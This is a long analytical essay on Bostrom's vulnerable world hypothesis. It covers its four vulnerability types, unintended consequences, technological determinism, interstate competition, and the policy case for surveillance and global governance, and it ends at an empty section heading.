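Intending an effect is different from foreseeing it. A commuter who drives to work knows that the car pollutes the air, but does not drive in order to pollute. *That's important, but* (2023), a study of how computer scientists anticipate the effects of their research, makes this distinction. Merton originally wrote of "unanticipated" consequences, which suggests that nobody foresaw them, whereas unintended consequences may be anticipated or not. The study also warns that the phrase "unintended consequences" can help people disown results they could have foreseen.

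Bostrom's four types of vulnerability differ on both points.

| Type | Who causes the harm | Do they want it? | Would a clear warning prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, "surprising strangelets" | Responsible people using a new technology | No | Probably, if everyone heeded it |
| 1, "easy nukes" | A few people in the apocalyptic residual | Yes, though the inventor may not | No, once the technology is widely available |
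| 2a, "safe first strike" | States and other powerful actors | They choose it, but under pressure | Not reliably |
| 2b, "worse global warming" | A great many ordinary people and firms | No, each wants only a private gain | Not by itself |

Whether Type 1 harm counts as unintended depends on whose intentions matter. In "easy nukes", Szilard is horrified by what others may do with his discovery and does not intend for it to destroy cities, but the person who detonates a bomb does. Szilard also foresees the danger from the beginning.

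A real inventor might be less perceptive. Winner notes that Philo Farnsworth had little sense of what his television tube would mean for society. A biologist could similarly publish a technique for making vaccines without realizing that it also helps to make pathogens. The danger would be a surprise at first, but it would persist after people noticed it, because some of them would want to use the technique to make pathogens.

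Some outcomes are hard to classify as either intended or accidental. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) describes a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. Nobody had planned this outcome, but calling it an accident would be misleading because agricultural research had favoured big producers for decades.

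The same could be true of black balls. The staff of a weapons laboratory may want only to defend their country and still be much more likely than hospital staff to discover a cheap way of killing millions. An explanation of such a discovery would have to include what governments pay laboratories to investigate as well as what anyone intended.

### The atmosphere in 1942 and the bomb of 1954

Type 0 is the clearest case of an unintended consequence. Bostrom introduces it with two episodes from the history of nuclear weapons.

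In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the scientists working on the atomic bomb, realized that a nuclear explosion would create temperatures never before seen on Earth. He thought it conceivable that they would start a self-sustaining thermonuclear reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer notified his superior and ordered further calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The Trinity test of 1945 confirmed this. The report on the question, dated 1946, concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but still recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

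Nine years after Trinity, American scientists made a serious mistake in a different calculation. They predicted that an early lithium-based thermonuclear bomb, tested in 1954 as Castle Bravo, would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only the isotope lithium-6 would contribute to the reaction, but lithium-7 contributed even more. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, about 1,000 times the Hiroshima explosion and nearly twice the top of their range. The blast destroyed much of the test equipment, and the fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

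Bostrom suggests that we were lucky the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first. He imagines a scenario, which he calls "Castle Bravissimo", in which a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and this fact was as easy to overlook as the role of lithium-7. In that world, life on Earth would have ended in 1945.

Having introduced the scenario as an accident, Bostrom then argues that it is not a perfect example of one. He supposes that careful work had shown a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and that settling the matter would take another ten years. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted everyone to wait. But they would also have feared that Germany was building a bomb and that Hitler might not stop for a 1 per cent risk, so they might have gone ahead. (In reality, according to Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway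 reaction with Hitler, and this may have made Hitler even less keen on the bomb.)

In this version nobody wants to destroy the world, but rivalry gives the leaders a reason to risk doing so. A 1 per cent chance of killing the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive means 23 million expected deaths, and most of those people lived in countries that had no say. Bostrom therefore classifies the case as Type 2a, though here the harm is not certain. He mentions a race to develop machine superintelligence as a possible real example.

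The reclassification depends on a detail that Bostrom added. In the original story the scientists overlook the danger, so they cannot be knowingly gambling on it. But a wartime team in a hurry may check its calculations less thoroughly, so rivalry could contribute to an honest mistake. For this reason Bostrom calls the original case ambiguous and tightens the definition of Type 0 to require that the disaster come from bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate. In a Type 0 case, even key actors who were cooperating well would wrongly decide that the benefits outweighed the risks.

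Bostrom's clearer example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this possibility and found the chance negligible. Bostrom thinks that if such a disaster happened, a flaw in the analysis would be a far more likely explanation than bad luck. Suppose an analysis gives a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the analysis is flawed and, if it is, one chance in 1,000 of disaster. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the analysis's estimate.

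Even this example involves some coordination problems. Bostrom notes that the officials who fund physics may value scientific curiosity more than the public does, and that countries compete for prestige by building accelerators.

### "Technology-fated" devastation

Bostrom describes Type 0 as "technology-fated accidental civilizational devastation". This is the most deterministic-sounding phrase in his paper, and it has some justification, because his definition of Type 0, unlike those of the other three types, does not mention the semi-anarchic default condition. If a technology carries a hidden risk of this kind, devastation is the default outcome however well the world is governed. A nomological determinist would have to say something close to this about every black ball.

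Chance also plays little part in the physics of these cases. The 1 per cent figure in "Castle Bravissimo" reflects the scientists' uncertainty. The atmosphere either would ignite or would not, so if the first explosion had proved harmless, an identical second one would have added no risk of this kind. In Type 1, by contrast, each new person who can build a bomb adds to the danger.

But the word "fated" is too strong. Bostrom explains in a note that Type 0 involves normally responsible people who proceed after "an ordinary amount of scrutiny". How much scrutiny is ordinary depends on a society's habits and institutions. A civilization that tests a new kind of bomb after a few months of calculation could be destroyed by a hidden risk that another civilization might avoid because it insists on ten years of study and outside review.

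Governance matters for Type 0 too, even though it isn't part of the definition. Bostrom says that extra caution by the first actor helps only if less careful actors don't rush in with the same technology, and a world with effective global governance could stop them. He also allows that leaders with great surveillance powers might be either more or less prone to foolish decisions.

Discovering a hidden risk in time may also create a different danger. If physicists proved that a certain experiment would destroy the planet, responsible laboratories would not run it, but the apocalyptic residual would have learned of a way to destroy the planet. The world would be safe as long as the experiment required an enormous accelerator, but if someone could run it in a garage, the discovery would have turned a Type 0 vulnerability into a Type 1 vulnerability.

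### Worse global warming

To illustrate Type 2b, Bostrom imagines several ways global warming could have been worse, besides a far more sensitive climate. Fossil fuels might have been more abundant and cheaper to extract, and clean energy more expensive. Greenhouse gases might have built up for a long time with little visible effect before temperatures suddenly rose. He adds that for warming to threaten civilization, we may also have to suppose that geoengineering could not reverse it.

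Bostrom concedes that a very sensitive climate is a rather remote possibility. Carbon dioxide was at about 4,000 parts per million in the Cambrian period, compared with about 410 when he wrote, so complex life might never have evolved if the climate were that sensitive. He suggests chlorofluorocarbons as a less remote possibility. These industrial chemicals, which damaged the ozone layer, are also potent greenhouse gases. Industry might have found them useful on a far larger scale, and their effects on the climate might have been severe but delayed.

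The people who cause the warming do not intend it. A factory owner wants cheap power and a driver wants to get to work. But they may know exactly what the combined result will be, and Bostrom uses a model to show why this knowledge might not stop them. Suppose an action saves each person who takes it X per cent of their annual income, and civilization is devastated if half the world's population takes it. Hardly anyone would take it at X = 0, but more people would as X rises. Bostrom thinks half the population might do so at a value below 1 per cent, which is $200 for someone who earns $20,000 a year.

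If people became altruistic enough to double the threshold from 1 to 2 per cent, the change would prevent disaster only where the saving was between those two figures. Bostrom bases his low estimate on how little most people give to global charities. He admits that it could be too pessimistic, since people may give up more to avoid causing harm than to do good.

A more accurate climate model would not change this calculation. Each person would still save the $200 and could reasonably think that one more car makes no noticeable difference. To change the result, people would need a tax, a treaty, a cheaper alternative or a strong shared norm.

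### Dangers that people can see coming

If everyone had a perfectly reliable forecast of what each new technology would do, most Type 0 disasters would not happen, because responsible people would stop. The forecast would help much less with Type 2b, where people already have a private reason to carry on, or with Type 2a, where a government may expect a war to be ruinous and still fear that its rival will strike first. It could make Type 1 worse, because the apocalyptic residual would learn which inventions to look for.

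Unintended-consequences determinism therefore covers Type 0 fully, Type 2b until people know the total effect, and Type 1 only from the viewpoint of an inventor who did not expect the misuse. The vulnerable world hypothesis could be true even if no Type 0 technology were possible. Most of Bostrom's argument concerns dangers that would persist after everybody understood them, and a theory about the limits of foresight cannot explain that persistence.

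The dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) best links unforeseen and foreseen dangers. As *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology* (2019) explains it, people can control a technology while it is young, but they then know too little about its harmful consequences. By the time they know more, the technology is widespread and entrenched, so changing it costs more and the status quo has an unfair advantage in the debate. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) makes the first half of this point about speculative technologies, which people have great power to steer while knowing little about how their actions will change the result.

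The mill owners who first adopted steam power did not know that burning coal would warm the planet. By the time scientists had established that it did, whole economies depended on fossil fuels. Global warming began as an unforeseen side effect and became a Type 2b problem that people understood but still found very hard to solve.

Héder (2021), in *AI and the resurrection of Technological Determinism*, connects such entrenchment to determinism through the idea of lock-in, a limited set of actors' ability to force later generations onto a certain technological path. He suggests that the scale of efforts to regulate a technology may reflect its potential for lock-in. On this view, later generations lose much of their freedom to choose because of what earlier people did.

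Bostrom cites Collingridge when he admits that slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones is a difficult strategic task. His remark that "we cannot un-invent" describes a different obstacle from entrenchment. A society can abandon an entrenched technology if it is willing to bear the expense, as governments showed when they phased out chlorofluorocarbons, but it cannot easily make everyone forget how to build something. Both obstacles are present in "easy nukes". Although nobody's livelihood depends on the bomb, everyone depends on the metal and electricity used to make it, and people would still know how to build it even if the authorities confiscated every battery.

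The dilemma does not apply to the purest Type 0 cases, because the first use destroys the world before anyone can learn from it. In the other cases people do learn, often in time to act. If they carry on anyway, it is because stopping would be expensive, some of them want the harm, or they expect their rivals to continue.

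## Hard and soft determinism, and competition as the mechanism

People often keep using a technology they know to be dangerous because they expect their rivals to use it. The harm then comes from the technology and the rivalry together. Historians use "hard" and "soft" determinism for views that differ on how much of such an outcome is due to the technology.

Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx distinguished hard from soft determinism in their introduction to *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), a collection about how far and by what means technology determines the forms a society takes. According to the course notes *Technological Determinism (MSTU 4020; Week 2)*, hard determinists think the power to bring about change lies in technology itself. Soft determinists place technology in a social, economic, political and cultural context, so the same machine can have different effects in different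 societies. The two views are best treated as the ends of a scale, since hardly anyone thinks society makes no difference.

Heilbroner, who took the phrase "soft determinism" from William James, held a position in between. He argued that the steam-mill needed workers who came to a factory at fixed hours, whereas the craftsmen of the hand-mill could work at home on their own schedule. But the Soviet Union used much the same machines as the capitalist countries, so he thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial manager. He expected the computer to bring technicians and bureaucrats, but would not say whether they would work for capitalists or commissars.

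How hard or soft a claim is depends on how much the outcome would change if the society were different but the technology stayed the same. The claim that a weapon makes devastation 99 per cent likely is hard if it applies to every society, and soft if it applies to only some kinds of society, however terrible the weapon is there.

### Changing one feature at a time

The semi-anarchic default condition has three features: limited preventive policing, limited global governance and diverse motives. The table shows whether changing only one of them would avert devastation, assuming people already have the dangerous technology. Its entries mostly follow Bostrom's account.

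| Vulnerability | Extremely effective policing in every state | Effective global governance | Different motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, "easy nukes" | Yes, in many cases | Not by itself, but it could compel reluctant states to police | Only if the apocalyptic residual almost disappears |
| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | No, and it might make things worse | Yes | Possibly, since only a few governments have to change |
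| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | Not by itself, since some states may refuse to regulate | Yes, by making every state regulate | Only if the private gain is small |
| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | No | Only if it makes people more cautious | No, since nobody wants the harm |

A hard determinist would have to answer "no" for every type. Type 0 comes close to a "no", but in each of the other types at least one change would probably be enough, so the effect claim is a form of soft determinism.

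Better policing could make Type 2a worse because a state that controls its own citizens more closely may also be better at fighting. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on those states' ability to tax citizens, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda. Preventing Type 2b takes less surveillance than one might expect because dangerous emissions build up slowly, so a government can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape.

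The table also assumes that each feature changes completely. Partial changes can have much less effect, which is one reason the hypothesis seems more deterministic than it is.

### The arithmetic of the apocalyptic residual

If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the group numbers about 8,000 worldwide. The world would not be much safer if most of them were incompetent. Suppose each has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever releasing a deadly pathogen. The expected number of releases is eight, and the probability of at least one is about 99.97 per cent. An isolated town of 10,000 people with the same mix of motives and the same weapon would have only about a 1 per cent chance of containing a single member of the residual.

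Since punishment doesn't deter these people, the police have to stop them before they act. How reliable the police need to be depends on the weapon. Suppose each of the 8,000 tries to destroy a city, and civilization can survive the loss of fewer than 300 cities. Police who stopped 97 per cent of the attackers would leave 240 cities in ruins, which is horrific but below the threshold. If a single pathogen release is enough to cause devastation, the police would have to stop about 99.9994 per cent of the attackers, or all but one in 156,000, to have a 95 per cent chance of preventing every release.

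The alternative is to reduce the number of people who want to attack. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of Type 1 risk. The exact share is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, divided by the number of orders of magnitude across which the number of attackers needed might lie.

A technology that needed more than 8,000 attackers would not create a Type 1 vulnerability, so the number needed must be between one and 8,000, a range of about 3.9 orders of magnitude. On this estimate, halving the residual removes about 8 per cent of the risk.

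The same calculation applies to policing, because an attacker the police stop in time does no more damage than someone who never wanted to attack.

| Change | Attackers who remain | Share of Type 1 risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the residual | 4,000 | 8% |
| Police stop 90 per cent | 800 | 26% |
| Police stop 99 per cent | 80 | 51% |
| Police stop 99.9 per cent | 8 | 77% |

Only very large changes in society make much difference here, but a hard determinist has to deny even that.

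These results depend heavily on spreading the uncertainty evenly across orders of magnitude, which Bostrom says we should "arguably" do. If most black balls resembled "easy nukes" and needed about 300 attackers to cause devastation, halving the residual from 8,000 to 4,000 would not prevent it, but police who stopped 97 per cent of attacks nearly always would.

### Safe first strike

A Type 2a vulnerability can lead to catastrophe even when no one involved is a fanatic. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, two governments may both prefer peace and still go to war, because whichever attacks first can destroy the other's weapons.

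Suppose each government assigns a loss of 0 to peace, 100 to suffering a first strike, and 10 to launching one, because of fallout and a worldwide depression. If it thinks its rival will attack with probability p, waiting has an expected loss of 100p, so attacking is better whenever p is above 10 per cent. If the rival could retaliate, and the loss from launching a strike rose to 90, attacking would be better only when p was above 90 per cent.

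The technology changes the threshold, and the political relationship determines whether fear reaches it. If two governments trust each other as Finland and Sweden do, p is close to zero and the 10 per cent threshold hardly matters. But a government that considers an attack unlikely may become more afraid if it realizes that its rival is less confident and might strike first out of caution. Leaders horrified by mass killing might count a first strike as a loss of 50, which would raise the threshold to 50 per cent. Global governance could remove the problem by dismantling the weapons and inspecting every state.

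The Cold War is evidence that technology can have a strong effect even when the rivalry stays much the same. According to Bostrom, early American plans favoured a pre-emptive attack in a crisis much more than later ones did. By the mid-1960s both sides had weapons reasonably likely to survive a first strike, particularly missiles on submarines, and many strategists think this made the standoff more stable. Other ways of protecting the weapons had drawbacks. Keeping bombers constantly in the air was expensive and increased the risk of accidents. Building large numbers of hardened missile silos could protect one side's weapons but would also threaten the other with a first strike.

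Even so, a safe first strike doesn't make war inevitable. If each government is confident that the other will wait, neither gains by attacking, so peace can hold. But that confidence has to last through every crisis. If it had a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, the probability of war would be about 64 per cent within 50 years and 95 per cent within 150.

Bostrom's definition of Type 2a is also weaker than his hypothesis. A Type 1 vulnerability has to make devastation "extremely likely", but a Type 2a vulnerability requires only that powerful actors be able to cause devastation and "face incentives" to do it. A weak incentive would meet this definition without making devastation likely. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, though not many, and did not attack the Soviet Union. In a note, Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled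 a time when the Americans knew where the Soviet submarines were and could have done "something quite serious" to those carrying missiles. The Soviet Union had other nuclear weapons, so a first strike would not have been safe, but a partial advantage was evidently not enough to start a war.

### Military–economic adaptationism

Governments that would prefer a safer world still build the weapons that make a first strike tempting. Allan Dafoe offers an explanation in his theory of "military–economic adaptationism", which holds that military and economic competition can confine societies and their technologies to a narrow range of paths, even if nobody wants the overall result. A state that refuses a very useful technology loses wars or markets to states that accept it, so it eventually copies them or loses its influence.

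Dafoe treats this as a special case of a broader theory, "sociotechnical selectionism", in which societies try different combinations of technology and social organization, and some combinations last longer than others. When consumers' tastes or an interest group's power determines which ones last, the outcome varies between societies. Social constructivists, who study how social groups shape technology, concentrate on these cases. Local preferences matter much less when competition with rivals determines which combinations last.

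The theory's first condition is intense and prolonged competition. For competition to produce a predictable result, some arrangements must also work much better than others for nearly everyone, and they must spread by imitation or conquest. Suppose 100 states have equal economies, and one adopts a method that makes its economy grow 2 per cent faster each year than the others. After 50 years it has under 3 per cent of total output. After 200 years it has about a third, and after 300 years nearly 80 per cent. If the competition ended after 50 years, the states that refused the method would have lost little of their share of output. If two methods worked equally well, competition would not favour either, and the choice could depend on local tastes.

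Dafoe uses the difference between small and large scales to reconcile determinists with their critics. A historian who studies one arms factory will find inventors, officers and workers arguing over a design, any of whom might have won. Another who compares the great powers over two centuries will find that they all ended up with rifles and railways, and both historians can be right. The review *Does Technology Drive History?* describes a similar view held by the historian Thomas Misa, who thinks that determinist claims fail at the smallest scale, but that someone who looks only at that scale will miss the large trends. He recommends studying institutions of intermediate size, between the individual and the state or between the firm and the market.

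The vulnerable world hypothesis covers the whole world and sets no date, so the story of one scientist who refused to work on weapons is weak evidence against it. But a theory about competing states doesn't automatically apply to the world as a whole, because competition selects among many states and there is only one global civilization. If that civilization is in ruins, it has no successful rival to copy.

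Competition also favours technologies that help the states that use them. It could lead states to a first-strike weapon, which offers an advantage over a rival even though everyone would be safer without it. But no government benefits when its own citizens have an easy recipe for destroying cities. Governments might discover such a recipe by accident while looking for something useful, but they would have a strong reason to suppress it. A state that couldn't prevent these attacks would fall behind a state with better police, so in Type 1 cases competition could push governments to improve their policing and so leave part of the semi-anarchic condition. This pressure is much less useful against a pandemic, since a careful state may suffer as badly as the careless state where the disease began.

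### Competition without a world government

Dafoe's condition of intense and prolonged competition differs from Bostrom's feature of limited global governance. Without a world government, nobody can reliably prevent states from competing, but states don't necessarily compete intensely. Finland and Sweden, for example, don't arm against each other, even though no world authority stops them from doing so.

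Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* is the best historical test of the role of competition. They wanted to explain why many countries adopt many new technologies quickly at some times and slowly at others. They extended an existing data set by more than 16,000 observations and studied twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about 200 years.

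Milner and Solstad attribute the changing pace of technology adoption to the distribution of power among states. They argue that when a few states hold most of the world's power, the others have less reason to fear falling behind. When power is more dispersed, competition is stronger and governments do more to promote new technology. They found that countries adopted technologies faster when power was less concentrated, and that changes in concentration came before changes in adoption. There was no world government at any time in the two centuries they studied, so its absence cannot by itself explain why the pace varied.

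In their account, competition also has to overcome strong domestic opposition. New technology threatens existing businesses and jobs, so those who stand to lose lobby their governments to block it. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate that such lobbying accounts for half of the variation in how technologies spread. A foreign threat gives leaders a reason to override this opposition. Stalin said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten years or go under.

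This is good evidence that competition speeds up the spread of technology, but much weaker evidence that it determines which technologies the world ends up with. Milner and Solstad studied adoption rather than invention, and they note that seven countries accounted for about 84 per cent of the world's research and development spending in 1995. Competition might affect invention differently. Their results also concern the speed of adoption, and a world that adopts technologies more slowly might still adopt the same ones. The development claim would then be unaffected, because its only condition on timing is "at some point".

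Others object that people can resist the pressure. According to Jedlička, Roland denies that military technologies are inevitable. A common example is Japan's 250-year ban on firearms, but Japan was unusually isolated in that period. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy. This fits Dafoe's theory well, because the Japanese had a real choice as long as foreign competition was weak.

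Governments also respond to what they believe about a technology, which may be false. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, observes that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative, and that military historians can slip into deterministic explanations without noticing. A state may copy a useless weapon because its generals think it won someone else's war. Competition should correct such mistakes over a long enough time, but a first strike leaves no time for correction. Bostrom remarks that a side striking first in the Cold War might have wrongly believed it would escape largely unharmed, because war planners mostly ignored the possibility of a nuclear winter.

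The institutions that build weapons can also keep an arms race going. Jedlička describes how the success of the Manhattan Project helped the American military–industrial complex grow, as government and business spent heavily on sciences with military uses. Thomas Hughes's idea of "technological momentum" explains why timing matters here. As *Does Technology Drive History?* summarises it, people shape a technological system fairly freely while it is young, but a large, mature system gains inertia and shapes them in turn. Many atomic scientists favoured international control of atomic energy after the war, but by then they had little influence over nuclear policy.

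### Heilbroner's epoch

Heilbroner connected determinism with a lack of control half a century before Bostrom's paper. He concluded in 1967 that technological determinism is "peculiarly a problem of a certain historic epoch". In this epoch, which he called "high capitalism and low socialism", technical change is under way but "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary".

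Heilbroner's mechanism resembles Dafoe's but relies mainly on markets. Once capitalism was established, market considerations largely determined which improvements firms adopted and how the effects spread through the economy. Laissez-faire ideology, which opposed government interference in markets, made it harder to soften the disruption. Technology therefore seemed to be an impersonal force, although Heilbroner pointed out that the steam-mill was as much a product of the rising class of inventor-manufacturers as its cause. He thought technology could also seem impersonal under a socialism devoted to maximizing output or minimizing costs.

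Heilbroner and Bostrom therefore agree that technology has so much power over society because society lacks the means to control it, and that this could change. Heilbroner thought the problem would remain until there was public control over technology "far greater than anything that now exists", which is close to Bostrom's idea of leaving the semi-anarchic default condition.

But Heilbroner and Bostrom have different controls in mind. Heilbroner was mainly concerned with how market societies direct their own technical change. A country with a powerful planning ministry might have the kind of control he meant and still be in a semi-anarchic world, as the Soviet Union was throughout the nuclear arms race. They also discuss different effects. Heilbroner wanted to explain how machines change work and social class, while Bostrom is concerned with the destruction of civilization.

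Heilbroner also expected new technology to push societies towards much more organization and deliberate control. If he was right, technology itself helps to end the epoch. Bostrom sees such a trend in surveillance, which is becoming cheaper, but not in global governance. Heilbroner's forecast deserves some caution, because he also thought that society's surrender to market forces was declining, and decades of deregulation soon followed.

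### If the world cannot leave the default condition

The hypothesis makes an exception for a world that leaves the semi-anarchic condition, but that exception may matter little if the world has almost no chance of leaving it. Similarly, a person who falls from an aeroplane will die unless they have a parachute, but that exception doesn't help someone without one.

As before, let T stand for attaining the dangerous capabilities, A for remaining semi-anarchic and D for devastation. Then

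P(D | T) = P(D | T and A) × P(A | T) + P(D | T and not A) × P(not A | T).

Suppose devastation is 99 per cent likely if the world stays semi-anarchic and 1 per cent likely if it doesn't. If the world has an even chance of leaving that condition in time, the overall probability of devastation is 50 per cent. If it has only a 5 per cent chance, the probability is about 94 per cent, and the conditional claim is then close to an unconditional prediction of devastation.

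Competition gives some reason to think states are unlikely to coordinate. A state that disarms alone may leave itself vulnerable to those that don't, so each waits for the others. The Cold War superpowers achieved only limited disarmament, even though getting rid of most of their nuclear weapons could, by Bostrom's account, have saved them more than ten trillion dollars. He adds that negotiations can take so long that one country changes its mind by the time another is ready to join. Yet a biology laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain how to use it for mass destruction the next week.

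This is a serious argument, and pointing to the word "unless" in Bostrom's hypothesis doesn't answer it. Anyone who thinks the world has a 5 per cent chance of leaving the semi-anarchic default condition in time should expect devastation if the capabilities arrive, whatever they call their view.

But if the world stays semi-anarchic because governments distrust one another, the fatalism comes from a theory of international politics rather than from hard technological determinism. Testing that theory would mean studying treaties, alliances and the growth of states, and the history of invention would be of little help. Hard determinism would need a further argument that the technology itself keeps governments from cooperating. Some weapons may do this by making trust more dangerous, but others may frighten governments into cooperating, and better surveillance equipment may make treaties easier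 to verify.

The chance of leaving in time also varies with how quickly politics changes compared with how quickly the technology does its damage. Suppose that once a dangerous technology exists, the world has a 2 per cent chance each year of leaving the semi-anarchic condition and a 10 per cent chance each year of devastation. It then has about a one-in-six chance of getting out first. If it had started trying 50 years before the technology arrived, with the same 2 per cent chance each year, its overall chance would be about 70 per cent. If it started only once the technology existed, but better relations between rivals had reduced the yearly chance of devastation to 1 per cent, its chance would be about two in three.

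## Giving up dangerous technologies: the policy argument and the critics' charge

Even a world that stayed semi-anarchic could escape devastation if people gave up the dangerous research. Bostrom doubts that they would give up enough of it for long enough, and this doubt leads him to surveillance and global governance. The charge of technological determinism has a stronger basis in this policy argument than in the hypothesis itself, because here he discusses how far people can hold technology back.

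### The argument by elimination

Each of Bostrom's four ways to protect a vulnerable world would remove one of the conditions in his hypothesis. He argues that restricting technology and changing motives would protect it only partly, so a general solution requires extremely effective policing and effective global governance.

Some steps in the argument concern feasibility, meaning what people are able to do, and others concern value.

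| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| The options are to restrict technology, change motives, improve policing or improve global governance | Follows from the definition of the hypothesis |
| Stopping all invention is "hardly realistic" | Feasibility |
| Stopping all invention would itself be an existential catastrophe | Value |
| Giving up selected technologies protects against only some dangers, perhaps only for a time | Feasibility |
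| Nobody could change enough people's motives | Feasibility |
| Policing and global governance together would deal with most vulnerabilities | Feasibility |
| A general ability to prevent devastation is worth having | Value |

Bostrom calls the result a *pro tanto* reason, one that counts in favour of surveillance and global governance but that other reasons may outweigh. He says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who raises their estimate of that probability from 10 to 50 per cent should give the reason about five times as much weight, but might still reject the policy. He also warns that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, that people who feel watched might stop saying anything provocative, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better one.

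The hypothesis gives a reason to favour an ability to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, and to settle international disputes that could end in devastation. Critics sometimes take this reason to support more than it does. It doesn't favour a world government that runs everything else. It also doesn't require that whoever has this ability be legitimate. Bostrom says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower would in theory be enough if it became so dominant that it could impose a solution in an emergency.

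The four options don't explicitly include better defences. A cheap vaccine might end a vulnerability without anyone banning research or watching the public. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that mass surveillance is unnecessary even against an engineered pandemic, since vaccines, protective equipment or improvements to the immune system could also work. One commenter replied that a black ball devastates civilization by default, so a pathogen that masks could stop would not be one. The essay's author answered that surveillance is then necessary only by definition.

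The definition settles which inventions count as black balls, but not whether any exist. That depends partly on relative costs. The author suggests that if a virus costs $5 per infection, the antidote might need to be a vaccine that costs $1 per dose. Another commenter pointed out that discovering the weapon and the defence together might not be enough, because an attacker may need to succeed only once, while the defence may have to work everywhere. Bostrom's argument therefore also needs the claim that some defences will arrive too late or cost too much, which he treats as a possibility and doesn't try to prove.

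### Stopping all invention

Bostrom rejects a complete halt to technological development for two reasons, either of which would be enough. He counts ideas and institutional designs as technology, so a complete halt would require people everywhere to practically stop inventing. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that if it did happen, the resulting "permanent stagnation" would be an existential catastrophe.

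The claim about feasibility is hard to dispute, but hardly anyone proposes to stop all invention. Ćirković parodies it: "In its general form, repairing a car looks exceedingly unpromising." A society worried about technology doesn't have to give up all of it, just as a motorist whose car breaks down doesn't try to fix every part. Bostrom agrees, and says it can make sense to give up particularly dangerous lines of research. Closing down a whole field, for example, falls between that and stopping all invention, but he examines it only in the "easy nukes" story, where a ban on nuclear physics fails because the secret gets out.

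The claim about value depends on the definition of existential catastrophe, and Bostrom's includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. *Democratising Risk* quotes a 2002 paper in which he acknowledged that a failure to develop technological civilization counts as a disaster "because of the way we have defined existential risks". Cremer and Kemp object that this puts extinction in a nuclear war in the same category as a billion years of sustainable, equitable life without major technological progress. They think many people would find this counterintuitive, which is probably right, though they cite no survey on the question.

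A person can oppose a halt for more ordinary reasons. In a note, Bostrom describes the "bleeding world hypothesis", on which the world is already losing value at a significant rate. For example, people are dying of old age, and others are suffering in ways that better technology could prevent. Anyone who cares about these people has a reason to want progress, even if they have no interest in the far future.

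The philosopher Toby Ord says in *The Precipice* (2020) that ending technological progress would ensure that natural risks destroy humanity. Cremer and Kemp reply that they have seen no convincing analysis showing that people couldn't survive with existing technology and better use of resources. They also see no reason why people couldn't develop defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes without developing every other technology.

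The time scale makes Ord's argument less urgent than it sounds. Cremer and Kemp cite an estimate that natural hazards have at most about a 0.05 per cent chance of causing extinction in a century. At that rate, humanity would have an even chance of surviving for about 139,000 years. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, mostly because of human activities. If the risk stayed that high, humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall below half within 400 years. But a halt wouldn't reduce the danger to the natural level, since people would still have nuclear weapons and know how to make them.

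Rejecting the claim about value isn't enough to defend a complete halt, because the claim about feasibility remains. But it changes how bad a halt would be compared with the danger. Bostrom's hypothesis concerns devastation, from which civilization might recover, whereas stagnation in his sense is permanent. On his values, certain stagnation would usually be worse than a risk of devastation. Someone who thinks a stagnant world could be good might reasonably choose stagnation to avoid that risk.

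### Changing what people want

Bostrom rejects changing people's motives as a general solution, mainly because only an enormous change would reduce Type 1 risk by much. He sees more use for this approach when only a few people can use a new technology, such as specialists in one kind of laboratory, because employers could then screen applicants.

Bostrom also notes that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might become cooperative enough to support stronger governance, even if the change were too small to prevent devastation by itself. Someone who rejects options one at a time can easily miss that one could make another possible.

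Policing might also worsen people's motives. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. If he is right, a surveillance system that became repressive would create more of the people it was supposed to stop. He calls this radicalization the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, though Ćirković also cites historians and political theorists on the destructive side of totalitarian ideology.

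Bostrom's arithmetic suggests that this would not cancel the benefit. If the residual is 8,000 people, police who stop 99.9 per cent of attackers leave eight attackers and about 23 per cent of the original Type 1 risk. If repression doubled the residual, the same police would leave 16 attackers and about 31 per cent of the risk. That is a substantial increase, but the world would still be much safer from these attackers than without the police. The calculation leaves out any harm the repressive state itself does.

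### Giving up selected technologies

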